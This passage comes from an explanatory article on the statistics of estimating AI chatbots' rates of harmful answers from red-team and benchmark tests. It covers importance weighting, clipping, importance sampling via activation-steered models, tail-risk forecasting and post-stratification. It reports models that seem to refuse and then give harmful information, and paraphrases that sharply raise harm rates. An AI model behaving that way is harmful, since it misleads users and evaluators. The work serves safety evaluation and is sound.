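‖(1/n) Σ w_i φ(x_i) − (1/m) Σ φ(z_j)‖²

while keeping every weight between 0 and a maximum B, and the average weight close to 1. If the only features are the two types of prompt, matching the share of ordinary requests requires 0.10 × w = 0.99, which again gives 9.9. With B set to 5 the method could not reach that value, and ordinary prompts would count for too little.

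*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) compared these methods on five collections of molecules, using the most unusual 15 percent of each collection as the target. It measured the gap between the actual and stated coverage of prediction sets. For molecules tested against HIV, the average gap was 18.5 percentage points without weights. Weights from a logistic classifier raised it to 29.7, while kernel mean matching lowered it to 8.7. For molecules tested on whether they enter the brain, all three gaps were above 30 points.

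Dropping the half of the target molecules least similar to the source reduced the gap to 1.3 points for HIV and 21.3 for entry into the brain. The resulting claim covers only the remaining molecules. A developer could do the same with prompts, but would then have to say which traffic the estimate leaves out.

### Why text prompts are difficult

Most text classifiers use an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents the meaning of a passage. Small differences between source and target add up across those numbers. Suppose the numbers are independent and normally distributed, and the source and target averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation on each. The table shows how well the best possible classifier could tell target from source (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) and the effective sample size as a share of a very large source sample.

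| Features | Best classifier's score | Effective share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 67% |
| 100 | 0.92 | 1.8% |
| 384 | 0.997 | 0.00002% |

The last row has as many features as the embedding Kaur used to compare red-team benchmarks with user queries. With that many features, about 4.7 million source prompts would provide as much information as one prompt from the target.

A sample of 1,000 would look better than this, because it would probably contain none of the rare prompts with enormous weights. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) shows the danger of missing such rare cases, in an experiment that sampled outputs from deliberately altered models and weighted them to represent the original model. In one batch of 1,024 outputs, a single output supplied 99.1 percent of the estimate. A batch from a model altered slightly differently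 did not contain that output, and its estimate was 283 times too low.

Red-team prompts are especially easy to separate from traffic because they often share a template or style. Near-perfect separation can produce weights that appear reliable. Afrin and Shihab had language models judge answers to eight kinds of task, from mathematics to summarisation, and state the probability that each was correct. They fitted a correction to these probabilities on one task and applied it to another, with and without importance weights. A classifier trained on the words in the questions usually separated the two tasks perfectly (median score 1.0), yet the median effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24.

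The classifier probably gave all 24 source questions similarly low odds of coming from the target task. Afrin and Shihab then rescaled the weights to an average of 1, which would make such weights nearly equal and hide how small they had been. Weighting did not change the average Brier score, the squared gap between probability and outcome, from 0.362. In an artificial test where the source and target overlapped, the same program reduced the score from 0.324 to 0.256, about as much as the true weights did. Afrin and Shihab conclude that the real tasks barely overlapped in this representation of the text, but they make no claim about others.

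Using fewer features can help. Tibshirani and colleagues show that if source and target differ only in how common each value of some simple feature is, the weight for the whole input equals the weight for that feature. In the chatbot example, the testers drew prompts at random from each type, so their sensitive prompts resemble the sensitive requests that users make, and they need only two weights. That resemblance would not hold for jailbreaks written to provoke a failure.

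### Clipping large weights

Testers often clip the weights, reducing any weight above a set maximum to that maximum. Clipping limits how much one case can change the estimate, but it also introduces bias, because inputs that are rare in the source then count for less than their share of the target. The table shows the effect in the chatbot example, where only the ordinary prompts have weights large enough to clip.

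| Maximum weight | Expected plain estimate | Expected self-normalised estimate | One ordinary failure adds (plain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0299% | 0.0299% | 0.99 points |
| 5 | 0.025% | 0.049% | 0.5 points |
| 1 | 0.021% | 0.19% | 0.1 points |

With the plain estimator, clipping leaves out some of the harm from ordinary requests, so the estimate is too low. With the self-normalised estimator, sensitive prompts gain the influence that ordinary ones lose, and a maximum weight of 1 makes the estimate more than six times too high. The effective sample size rises only from 102 to 121.

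With the plain estimator, a maximum weight of 1 may be a good compromise only if ordinary requests are very safe, which is what the test was supposed to measure. The estimate is then only 30 percent too low, and its standard error falls by almost nine tenths. If the harm rate of ordinary requests were instead 0.1 percent, the true rate on traffic would be 0.119 percent and the clipped estimate would average 0.03 percent.

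Clipping importance weights doesn't create overlap. *Transportable Causal Effect Estimation across Networks under Interference* (2026) makes this point about its own clipped weights and treats heavily clipped estimates as approximations.

### Weighting in published AI evaluations

Published safety evaluations rarely, if ever, reweight red-team results to match deployment traffic. A developer could use its own logs as the target sample, but outsiders usually can't. The closest examples from 2025 and 2026 transfer other kinds of evaluation results from one population to another.

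*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested whether a developer could use one model's responses to estimate the quality of another's. They collected responses to 4,961 prompts from Llama 3.3 70B and weighted each response by how much more likely another configuration was to produce it. The prompts stayed the same, so only the distribution of responses shifted. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments a model generates one at a time, so small differences multiply. If each of 200 tokens is 5 percent more likely under the other configuration, the weight is about 17,000.

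The effective sample size was 0.4 to 0.7 percent of the 4,961 responses, or about 20 to 35 responses, for a larger model, a changed system prompt and a deliberately unhelpful configuration. It was 26 percent for an identical copy of the original model, instead of the expected 100, apparently because of errors in the computed probabilities.

Landesberg and Narayan then smoothed the weights, which raised the effective sample size to between 82 and 95 percent for the three altered configurations. But the weighted estimates put pairs of configurations in the right order only 47 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Generating new responses from each configuration and scoring them with a calibrated judge gave the right order 94 percent of the time.

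They attribute this to the original model rarely producing the kinds of responses typical of the others. Suppose a group of cases makes up a share a of the target and b of the source, and outcomes within it have a standard deviation of at least σ. With correct weights, the standard error is then at least σa/√(bn). For ordinary prompts in the chatbot example, this gives 0.01 × 0.99/√(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.099 percentage points, which is nearly all of the standard error calculated earlier. Smoothing the weights does not increase the number of ordinary prompts in the test set.

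Human ratings need a further correction, because some raters skip disturbing content. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) divides the importance weight by the probability that a rater completes the rating. If a kind of conversation is twice as common in the target as in the test set, and raters complete only half of those ratings, each completed rating gets a weight of 4. The paper tests the method on data that include conversational safety ratings with deliberately added selection bias. It warns that such weights vary a lot when the inputs are text, and it adds a model of the outcome to reduce the resulting error.

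Other work measures the mismatch without correcting it. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the difficulty of the questions in 25 benchmarks, none of them a safety test. In 10 of these, questions would have to move by an average of at least 10 percent of the difficulty range to be evenly spread. The paper uses an even spread as its default when nobody knows the right target, so the result doesn't show how far the benchmarks are from real use. It also proves that running a benchmark more times can't reveal an improvement that occurs only in a range of difficulty where the benchmark has no questions. This result resembles the overlap condition.

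### Selection by outcome at a known rate

Importance weights for inputs don't help when selection depends on the outcome, because a given input is then more likely to cause harm in the sample than in the target. The tester can make a simple correction if they know how strongly the outcome affected selection. Epidemiologists have long used it in case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with a sample of those who don't. The political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng recommended it in 2001 for rare events such as wars.

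Suppose the chatbot company has found all 299 harmful replies to the million requests it received in a month and wants a model that predicts harm from the type of request. To save work, it keeps every harmful reply but only a random 1 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful replies kept | Harmless replies kept | Share harmful in sample | True harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 200 | 98 | 67% | 2% |
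| Ordinary | 99 | 9,899 | 1% | 0.01% |

The company fits a logistic model, in which the logarithm of the odds of harm is an intercept plus a term for each feature. Keeping 1 percent of the harmless replies multiplies the odds of harm by 100 for both types of request. The ratio between their odds, about 204, doesn't change, so only the intercept is wrong. The corrected intercept is

fitted intercept − ln[(ȳ / (1 − ȳ)) × ((1 − τ) / τ)],

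where ȳ is the share of harmful replies in the sample and τ is the share in the target, also called the base rate. Here ȳ is 2.9 percent and τ is 0.0299 percent, so the correction is ln 100, or 4.6. The intercept falls from −4.6 to −9.2, and the predicted harm rates become 0.01 percent for ordinary requests and 2 percent for sensitive ones.

The company can't learn the base rate τ from the sample, because its own sampling rule determined the mix. If it wrongly believed the base rate was 0.3 percent, the corrected model would predict a harm rate of 17 percent for sensitive requests. The harmful replies in the sample must also be typical of all harmful replies. If the company knew only about the harmful replies that users reported, and users mostly reported replies to sensitive requests, using the correct base rate would not fix the model.

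The correction can leave large errors. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) applied it to predictions of whether AI agents would complete their tasks. Adjusting for each agent's true base rate reduced the overall calibration gap for predicted failures from 0.106 to 0.042, but the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 was still 0.105. For Gemini 3 Pro, the success rate in some of the test data was 100 percent, which made the odds infinite and the correction meaningless.

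Estimating an unknown base rate from unlabelled cases adds another source of error. Afrin and Shihab used such estimates to adjust judges' probabilities when moving them between tasks. The adjustment helped in artificial tests where only the base rate changed, but it made the probabilities less accurate in 49 percent of transfers between real tasks.

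## Rare harms sampled with known probabilities

In most of the examples so far, testers had to work out afterwards how their test set differed from the target. Evaluators who design the selection themselves can avoid this. If a program draws each case with a probability they set, they can calculate the importance weights exactly.

Sampling with known probabilities helps most with harms too rare for ordinary sampling. Suppose a model gives one harmful answer in every 10,000 on average. To estimate that rate with a standard error of 10 percent of its value, a tester needs about 100 harmful answers, which means sampling about a million answers at random.

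### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws cases from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which harm is more common. Let p(x) be the probability of case x under the target, q(x) its probability under the proposal, and h(x) equal 1 if the case is harmful and 0 otherwise. With n draws from the proposal, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ [p(x_i) / q(x_i)] h(x_i).

This is the plain weighted estimator again, with the proposal as the source. Its average equals the true harm rate θ if the proposal can produce every harmful case the target can. The proposal may leave out harmless cases, since they add nothing to the sum.

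The ideal proposal is

q*(x) = p(x) h(x) / θ.

The ideal proposal, q*, draws only harmful cases, in the same proportions as they occur in the target distribution, p. Every draw then has a weight of p(x)/q*(x) = θ, the probability of harm under p, so a single draw gives the exact answer. Nobody can use q* directly, because its formula contains the unknown θ. A good proposal approximates q* by producing harm often, with the different kinds of harm in roughly the same proportions as in the target.

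An imperfect proposal can still greatly reduce the number of draws needed. Suppose it draws harmful cases in the same relative proportions as the target, but only a share s of its draws are harmful on average. The standard error from n draws, as a fraction of θ, is then √((1 − s)/(s n)). If half the draws are harmful, 100 draws give a standard error of 10 percent of θ, however rare the harm is in the target.

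### A proposal that misses most of the harm

A proposal that gets the proportions of different harmful answers wrong is more dangerous than one that produces too few of them. Suppose a chatbot answers a prompt harmfully 0.01 percent of the time. In a fifth of those cases it complies at once. In the rest it seems to refuse but then gives the harmful information. The table shows how often the chatbot and two possible proposals produce each kind of answer.

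| Answer | Chatbot | Balanced proposal | Weight | Skewed proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies at once | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0002 | 50% | 0.00004 |
| Seems to refuse, then complies | 0.008% | 40% | 0.0002 | 0.001% | 8 |
| Harmless | 99.99% | 50% | 2 | about 50% | 2 |

With 1,000 draws from the balanced proposal, about 500 answers are harmful. The estimated rate of harmful answers averages 0.01 percent, with a standard error about 3 percent as large. A sample of 1,000 answers from the chatbot itself would include no harmful ones about 90 percent of the time.

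The skewed proposal also produces about 500 harmful answers, but in 99 percent of runs all of them comply immediately. The estimate is then about 0.002 percent, a fifth of the true rate, and the usual 95 percent interval runs from 0.0019 to 0.0021 percent. In the other 1 percent of runs, a single harmful answer that doesn't comply immediately adds 0.8 percentage points to the estimate, or 80 times the true rate. The estimator is still unbiased because these rare, large overestimates balance the common underestimates. However, a single run will almost certainly give an estimate that is too low and looks precise.

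The usual checks don't reveal the problem. The effective sample size is about 500 for both proposals. The average weight is close to 1 even when the run misses the second kind of harm, because that kind makes up so little of the chatbot's output.

A common safeguard is to draw some of the cases from the target. If half the draws come from the chatbot and half from the skewed proposal, no weight can exceed 2. This makes the overestimates less extreme, but about 96 percent of runs still miss the second kind of harm and give an estimate near 0.002 percent. The evaluator needs some reason to believe that the proposal covers all the important ways the model can fail.

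### The chance of a harmful answer to one query

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to the answers a language model gives to a single query. Safety tests often collect just one answer per query, but a model that refuses once may comply if asked again.

Researchers gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without adding any jailbreak. They first collected one answer per request, with the model always choosing the most likely next token. Then they sampled 10,000 answers per request at random. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

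| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, one answer each | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Models that usually answer safely can still produce the figures in the right-hand column. If every query had a harm probability of about 0.013 percent per answer, around 74 percent of queries would produce at least one harmful answer in 10,000. Some of the increase may also come from judging errors. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63 percent of queries, even if every answer were harmless. Angell and colleagues list judging errors among their study's limitations.

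Collecting 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of compute, so the researchers use importance sampling instead. They sample from a less safe version of the same model, called the proposal, which they make with activation steering, a way of altering a model's internal activations while it writes. They can calculate the probability of any answer under both versions, and the ratio of the two probabilities gives the answer's exact weight. They choose among many possible versions by using a tenth of the queries to estimate which is closest to the ideal proposal.

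Estimates from 1,000 answers by the altered model generally agreed with brute-force estimates from 10,000 answers by the original. The method matched brute force with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues report that it can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would contain no harmful answer about 95 percent of the time.

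Landesberg and Narayan weighted one model's answers to represent other models, but this worked badly because the first model rarely wrote the way the others did. Angell and colleagues could choose the distribution they sampled from, and they kept it close to the original model's. They also needed it to cover only the harmful answers, not everything the original model might write.

The evidence is weaker for the rarest harms. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95 percent interval of about 0.05 to 0.18 percent, but with only one harmful answer, the top of the interval is more than 200 times the bottom. The comparison also leaves out queries for which brute force found no harm, so it selects by outcome. A query with a true harm probability of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10 percent chance of being included, and if it is, the brute-force estimate is at least ten times too high.

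Some of the importance-sampling estimates are far too small to check by brute force. For one query, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion. That may be right, but a proposal distribution that missed the model's main way of failing could produce a similar number.

Small changes in wording often changed the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimate rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28 percent with the worst paraphrase.

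Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect, so the result needs an independent check. On a subset of 100 queries, the researchers sampled 100 answers directly from each original model. With Llama-3.1-8B, the original wording produced at least one harmful answer for 11 percent of queries, and the worst paraphrase did so for 61 percent. The share rose from 5 to 31 percent with Phi-4 and from 17 to 64 percent with Qwen2.5-7B. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the same request worded differently.

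The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for made-up facts, and it helped most where these were rarest. But it requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for closed models. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't reason before answering. For longer conversations, an evaluator would also need to simulate the user's replies and multiply the sampling weights across turns.

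### From tested queries to unseen ones

A developer also wants to know about queries nobody has tested. If a model will receive a billion queries, most of the danger may come from a few that are much more likely than the rest to cause harm. A test set of 1,000 queries will probably contain none of them.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how bad the worst queries will be. They call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. Their forecast extends the pattern among the highest elicitation probabilities in the test set, in four steps:

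1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and has no upper limit.
2. Assume that the highest scores behave like those from a Gumbel distribution. Extreme-value theory shows that, for a wide range of distributions, the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three types of distribution after rescaling, and the Gumbel is one of them.
3. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. The Gumbel formula is S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−exp(−(ψ − μ)/β)), where μ and β set its location and spread. For high scores this is close to exp(−(ψ − μ)/β), so ln S(ψ) is close to a straight line, aψ + b, with a negative slope.
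4. Fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, the score that one query in n should exceed. Then convert this score back into a probability.

Under this model, the logarithm of the worst probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the fitted line gives a probability of 1 in a million for the worst query in 100, and 1 in 10,000 for the worst in 1,000. The base-10 logarithm has shrunk by one third, from −6 to −4. Shrinking it by another third gives −2.67, which is a probability of 0.2 percent for the worst query in 10,000. The forecast for the worst in 100,000 is 1.7 percent.

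Extreme-value theory doesn't determine which of the three types applies. Jones and colleagues motivate the Gumbel partly by analogy with scaling laws, the regular relationships between a language model's errors and the amount of computation used to train it. They leave testing how well each type fits to future work. If the true tail is heavier than the Gumbel's, the forecasts will eventually be too low.

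They tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each. In most tests they measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, because calculating it takes only one run of the model. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

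The Gumbel forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the test queries was wrong by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. The Gumbel forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the truth 72 percent of the time, so the rest must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The Gumbel forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, and the log-normal forecasts were too low in 72 percent.

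Results were better in a smaller test that came closer to measuring real misuse. Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key ingredient or step. In the cases where no test query had an elicitation probability above 50 percent but a later query did, the method predicted this 75 percent of the time.

They also forecast the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one harmful answer when each of n queries gets a single response:

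1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n).

As with repeated attempts to extract a deleted record, this can be high even if no single query is especially dangerous.

All these forecasts assume that the tested and future queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say they study only the change in the number of queries between evaluation and deployment, not shifts in their distribution. They split a single pool of generated queries for their experiments, so the assumption held by design. They hope past traffic will often resemble future traffic, but note that attackers may adapt to the model and users may find new uses for it.

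A shift between the test set and real traffic could make a forecast based on just ten queries badly wrong. If a dangerous kind of query is common in real traffic but missing from the test set, the fitted line describes only the tail of the other queries.

Angell and colleagues improve one part of this approach by replacing the probability of a fixed sentence with their estimate of the probability of any harmful answer. They put all 7,725 paraphrases together, randomly chose 30 percent as the evaluation set and treated the rest as deployment. If a share F(τ) of the evaluation queries have a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is about

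1 − F(τ)^n.

This approximation worked well at several thresholds. It needs no assumption about the shape of the tail, but it can't predict harm probabilities higher than the highest one in the evaluation set. Angell and colleagues split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every original question had versions in both parts. The experiment therefore tested predictions for new wordings of familiar questions. Testing predictions for new questions would require keeping all versions of a question in the same part.

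### The number of answers before an unsafe one

The same risk can be expressed as a waiting time, the number of answers a model gives to a prompt until the first unsafe one. Davidov, Freidkin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, predict a lower bound on this number for each new prompt. With a target miss rate of 10 percent, the first unsafe answer should come before the bound for at most 10 percent of prompts.

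The first unsafe answer may take millions of attempts to appear, and the evaluator has to stop long before that. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They know only that those patients survived at least until the study ended. Statisticians call such observations censored and use methods known as survival analysis to learn from them.

Davidov and colleagues first train a model to predict, from a prompt's text, how many answers it will take to get an unsafe one. This model may be wrong, so they use separate calibration prompts to decide how far to lower or raise its predictions. For any candidate set of bounds, they need to know how often an unsafe answer comes before the bound. They can observe this only for prompts where they generate enough answers to reach the bound, and higher bounds require more answers.

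The evaluators therefore choose at random which calibration prompts to test in full. If they test a prompt with probability π, its result gets a weight of 1/π. They know these weights exactly because they set π when they divided up the sampling budget. In a medical study, researchers have to estimate the weights, because patients drop out for their own reasons.

For example, suppose the candidate bound is 100 answers for 600 calibration prompts and 1,000 answers for another 400. Testing every prompt up to its bound would take 460,000 answers. The evaluators could instead test all of the first group and a random tenth of the second, for 100,000 answers. If 48 of the 600 and 5 of the 40 tested in the second group produce an unsafe answer too early, the estimated miss rate is

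(48 + 10 × 5) / 1,000 = 9.8%.

Without weights, the estimated miss rate would be 53/640, or 8.3 percent. The procedure repeats the weighted calculation for many candidate sets and keeps the highest bounds whose estimated miss rate is at most 10 percent, the limit used here.

Large weights make the result less certain. If there are n calibration prompts and no weight exceeds γ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the coverage on new prompts is at least

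1 − α − √[(2γ² + 5) ln(1/δ) / n].

With 19,900 calibration prompts, α at 10 percent and δ at 5 percent, this guarantees coverage of 85.6 percent if the maximum weight is 2, but only 72 percent if it is 10. Davidov and colleagues keep the weights small by capping the bounds, so that no prompt requires too many answers. They also choose the testing probabilities that minimise the average weight within the budget. These probabilities are proportional to one over the square root of the bound, up to a maximum of 1, so below that maximum a prompt with a bound four times as high is tested half as often.

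They tested this method on 99,442 sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for measuring toxic language. Llama 3.2 1B completed the first half of each sentence, and a classifier decided whether the result was toxic. Coverage stayed close to the 90 percent target at every budget tested. With a simpler way of dividing the budget, the bounds failed too often at low budgets and varied a lot between runs.

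A high bound for one prompt is weaker evidence than it may seem. If the predictions were exact, a bound of 1,000 answers would correspond to a harm probability of about 1 in 9,500 per answer, because 10 percent of waits for a harmful answer would end within the bound.

The guarantee is also marginal and assumes that calibration and future prompts are independent draws from one distribution. Davidov and colleagues warn that it may fail for jailbreaks or when user behaviour changes. Like other marginal guarantees, it doesn't hold for prompts that someone selects by their bounds, for example to skip further safety checks on those with the highest bounds. Davidov and colleagues plan to extend their method to handle this kind of selection.

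### Crash rates for automated vehicles

Engineers who test automated vehicles have used importance sampling on a larger scale. Crashes are so rare that a car may have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to show it is as safe as a human driver, and each new version of the software may need a new test. In simulation, testers can make traffic more dangerous than usual and then weight the results to correct for the added danger.

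Weighting test results to match real driving is hard because a drive involves thousands of decisions by other drivers. If the test changes the probabilities of all of them, the weight is a product of thousands of ratios and varies enormously. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) proposed changing only the few decisions that matter for a crash. Few decisions matter because most crashes involve few vehicles and develop quickly. About 91.5 percent of fatal injuries in US road crashes in 2018 were in crashes with one or two vehicles.

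Suppose a nearby driver has a 1 in 10,000 chance of cutting in dangerously at a certain moment, and the test raises this to 1 in 10. If the driver cuts in and causes a crash, the crash gets a weight of 0.001. Every driver who behaves as usual contributes a factor of 1, so the weight stays manageable even on a long drive.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to control when another vehicle makes a dangerous move, and with what probability. They discarded training data from moments with no risk of a crash, which made up more than 99 percent of the data. They penalised the network for crashes that carried large weights in the estimate, since those add most to the variance, rather than simply rewarding it for causing crashes.

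The basic experiment simulated a car driving 400 metres on a two-lane highway. In ordinary traffic, the car crashed about once in 6.3 million tests. In the dangerous traffic, it crashed about once in 312 tests, roughly 20,000 times as often. After weighting, the crash rates from the two environments agreed within the precision of the experiment. To get a 90 percent interval of plus or minus 30 percent, the testers needed about 91,000 tests in dangerous traffic and 190 million in ordinary traffic.

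The researchers also simulated 234 million tests in ordinary traffic, so they could check the result. Those tests produced only about 37 crashes, so the comparison could easily miss a bias of less than about a quarter.

The same study includes a real example of how a proposal can find more failures but be worse at measuring how often they happen. In an alternative training method, the network learned from the dangerous traffic it was generating itself. The number of crashes rose sharply during training, as though the test were improving, but the weighted crash rate came out too low. The network had probably learned to cause some kinds of crash very often while missing others, like the skewed proposal for the chatbot.

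Feng and colleagues then put a real car on two test tracks. A computer added virtual traffic around it, and the car's software, the open-source system Autoware, responded to the traffic as if it were real. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They calculated that tests with ordinary traffic would have taken more than 20 million runs on each track, so the track results have not been checked that way.

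Work since then has moved towards independent testing and commercial systems. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) reviews ways to reduce testing and suggests using importance sampling to quantify the benefit of choosing test drives deliberately. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies two related search methods to a commercial self-driving truck system, which it describes as a first. Both methods found failures where ordinary random simulation had found none. As with red-team results, a list of such failures doesn't give a crash rate unless the testers also know how likely each one is in ordinary traffic.

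Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose a test that outside organisations could run without seeing a car's software. One part checks basic skills, such as responding to a vehicle that cuts in. The other estimates the crash rate by simulating trips in dangerous traffic and weighting the results by how likely that traffic is. In *Part II* (2026), they applied both parts to a newer version of Autoware, which passed 6 of 14 skill tests. From about 3,500 laps of a simulated town, they estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. The laps also revealed a fault that could leave the car stuck at a roundabout, which the developers fixed.

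At that crash rate, the testers could have managed without importance sampling, because about 10,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic would have produced 30 crashes. A car as safe as a human driver would have to travel 10 million miles to produce as many, so importance sampling would make a real difference for testing it.

The weights in such a test are exact only for the simulated traffic, so the estimate will be wrong if the simulation gets the frequency of dangerous manoeuvres wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore simulated human drivers and compared their crash rate with five years of records from Michigan. The rate was 2.93 crashes per million miles in the simulation and 3.00 in the records, with a similar mix of crash types. This is good evidence that the simulated traffic is realistic on average, though people may drive differently around an automated car.

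The estimate also leaves out some causes of crashes. Liu and colleagues gave the software the exact positions of all other vehicles, so it could not crash by failing to detect one. They also limited the test to daytime driving in sunny or cloudy weather. They describe the gap between simulation and reality as one of the biggest challenges for this kind of testing.

Chatbot developers can calculate the exact probability of an answer to a given prompt, but they have no comparable model of what users will ask. Angell and colleagues suggest building a model of ordinary prompts and using it to estimate how often rare failures would occur in real use.

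## Post-stratification and models of the outcome

A developer without a model of what users will ask can often still count how many requests of each broad type arrive in a month. Post-stratification uses those counts to correct a selected test set. The developer sorts cases into strata (non-overlapping groups based on recorded features), measures the harm rate in each, and weights each rate by the stratum's share of the target:

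estimate = Σ W_h r̂_h

Here W_h is the share of the target that falls in stratum h, and r̂_h is the share of that stratum's tested cases that caused harm. If the chatbot's 100 ordinary prompts produce no failures and its 900 sensitive prompts produce 18, the estimate is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 2% = 0.02%.

This is importance weighting with one weight per stratum. If n_h of the n tested cases belong to stratum h, each of them gets the weight W_h / (n_h / n). Summing the weighted outcomes in the stratum and dividing by n gives W_h r̂_h, as in the formula. With exact shares, the expected estimate for the chatbot therefore equals the true rate, 0.0299 percent.

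In the earlier example, a model that always failed got an estimated harm rate of 109.9 percent. Post-stratification would give 100 percent, because it uses the number of cases that actually ended up in each stratum.

The method assumes that tested and untested cases within a stratum fail at the same rate. If the tested cases in stratum h fail more often by b_h, the estimate is too high by Σ W_h b_h on average. Suppose the sensitive test prompts are jailbreaks that succeed 10 percent of the time, while users' sensitive requests lead to harm 2 percent of the time. The estimate then averages 0.11 percent, nearly four times the true rate. An error of only 0.08 percentage points in the rate for ordinary requests, which make up 99 percent of traffic, would bias the estimate by about the same amount.

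### Dividing the prompts between strata

An estimate that is right on average can still leave a wide range of failure rates possible. In the earlier example of the weighted test set, finding no failures in 100 ordinary prompts is still consistent with a failure rate of almost 3 percent on all traffic, about a hundred times the true rate, and adding sensitive prompts can't lower that limit.

To find the best way to divide 1,000 prompts, start with the variance of the post-stratified estimate:

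Σ W_h² S_h² / n_h

S_h is the standard deviation of outcomes in stratum h, which for a harm rate r is √(r(1 − r)). Adding one prompt to a stratum lowers the variance of the estimate by about W_h² S_h² / n_h². If this reduction were larger in one stratum than in another, the testers could lower the variance by moving a prompt from the second to the first. The reductions are therefore equal at the best division, so n_h must be proportional to W_h S_h. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation.

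W_h S_h is 0.99 × 1% = 0.99% for ordinary requests and 0.01 × 14% = 0.14% for sensitive ones. About 88 percent of the prompts should therefore be ordinary, nearly the reverse of the proportions in the red-team set. The table compares several ways to divide 1,000 prompts. The last column assumes that no ordinary prompt fails and that the failure rate for sensitive prompts is known to be 2 percent.

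| Ordinary / sensitive prompts | Standard error, all traffic | Standard error, sensitive requests | Upper limit, all traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 900 (red-team set) | 0.099 points | 0.47 points | 2.94% |
| 990 / 10 (same mix as traffic) | 0.054 points | 4.4 points | 0.32% |
| 876 / 124 (Neyman) | 0.036 points | 1.3 points | 0.36% |

The red-team set is a poor design for estimating the rate on all traffic but a good one for estimating the rate on sensitive requests. When only sensitive requests matter, the sensitive stratum has a target share of 1 and the ordinary stratum a share of 0, so ordinary prompts add nothing to the estimate. Developers who want both rates have to compromise on the design or run two tests.

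Even with Neyman allocation, 1,000 prompts are too few, because the standard error is larger than the true rate of 0.0299 percent. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of that rate would take about 143,000 prompts, compared with 334,000 drawn at random from traffic.

The formula also requires the standard deviations, which testers don't know before the test. A moderate mistake doesn't reduce precision very much. If testers guessed that one ordinary request in a million causes harm, instead of one in 10,000, they would use 414 ordinary prompts and get a standard error of 0.049 points. Relying on a small pilot is riskier. A pilot of 200 ordinary prompts would show no failures 98 percent of the time, which suggests a standard deviation of zero. The formula would then assign no further prompts to 99 percent of the traffic.

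Similar mistakes happen with real data. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used 19 question-answering systems whose answers people had already checked against the cited evidence. For each system, the researchers simulated collecting 250 of the 1,000 human labels. They sorted the answers into ten strata by an automatic judge's score and used the judge's uncertainty to guess how much the human labels would vary.

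This lowered the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, compared with dividing labels in proportion to stratum size. The change in error ranged from a 49.5 percent reduction to a 71.7 percent increase. In the worst case, the judge was almost certain that the answers in its top stratum had support, and the formula cut that stratum from 25 labels to five. People agreed with the judge on only 77 percent of those answers. A safety judge that is overconfident about ordinary requests could mislead a developer in the same way.

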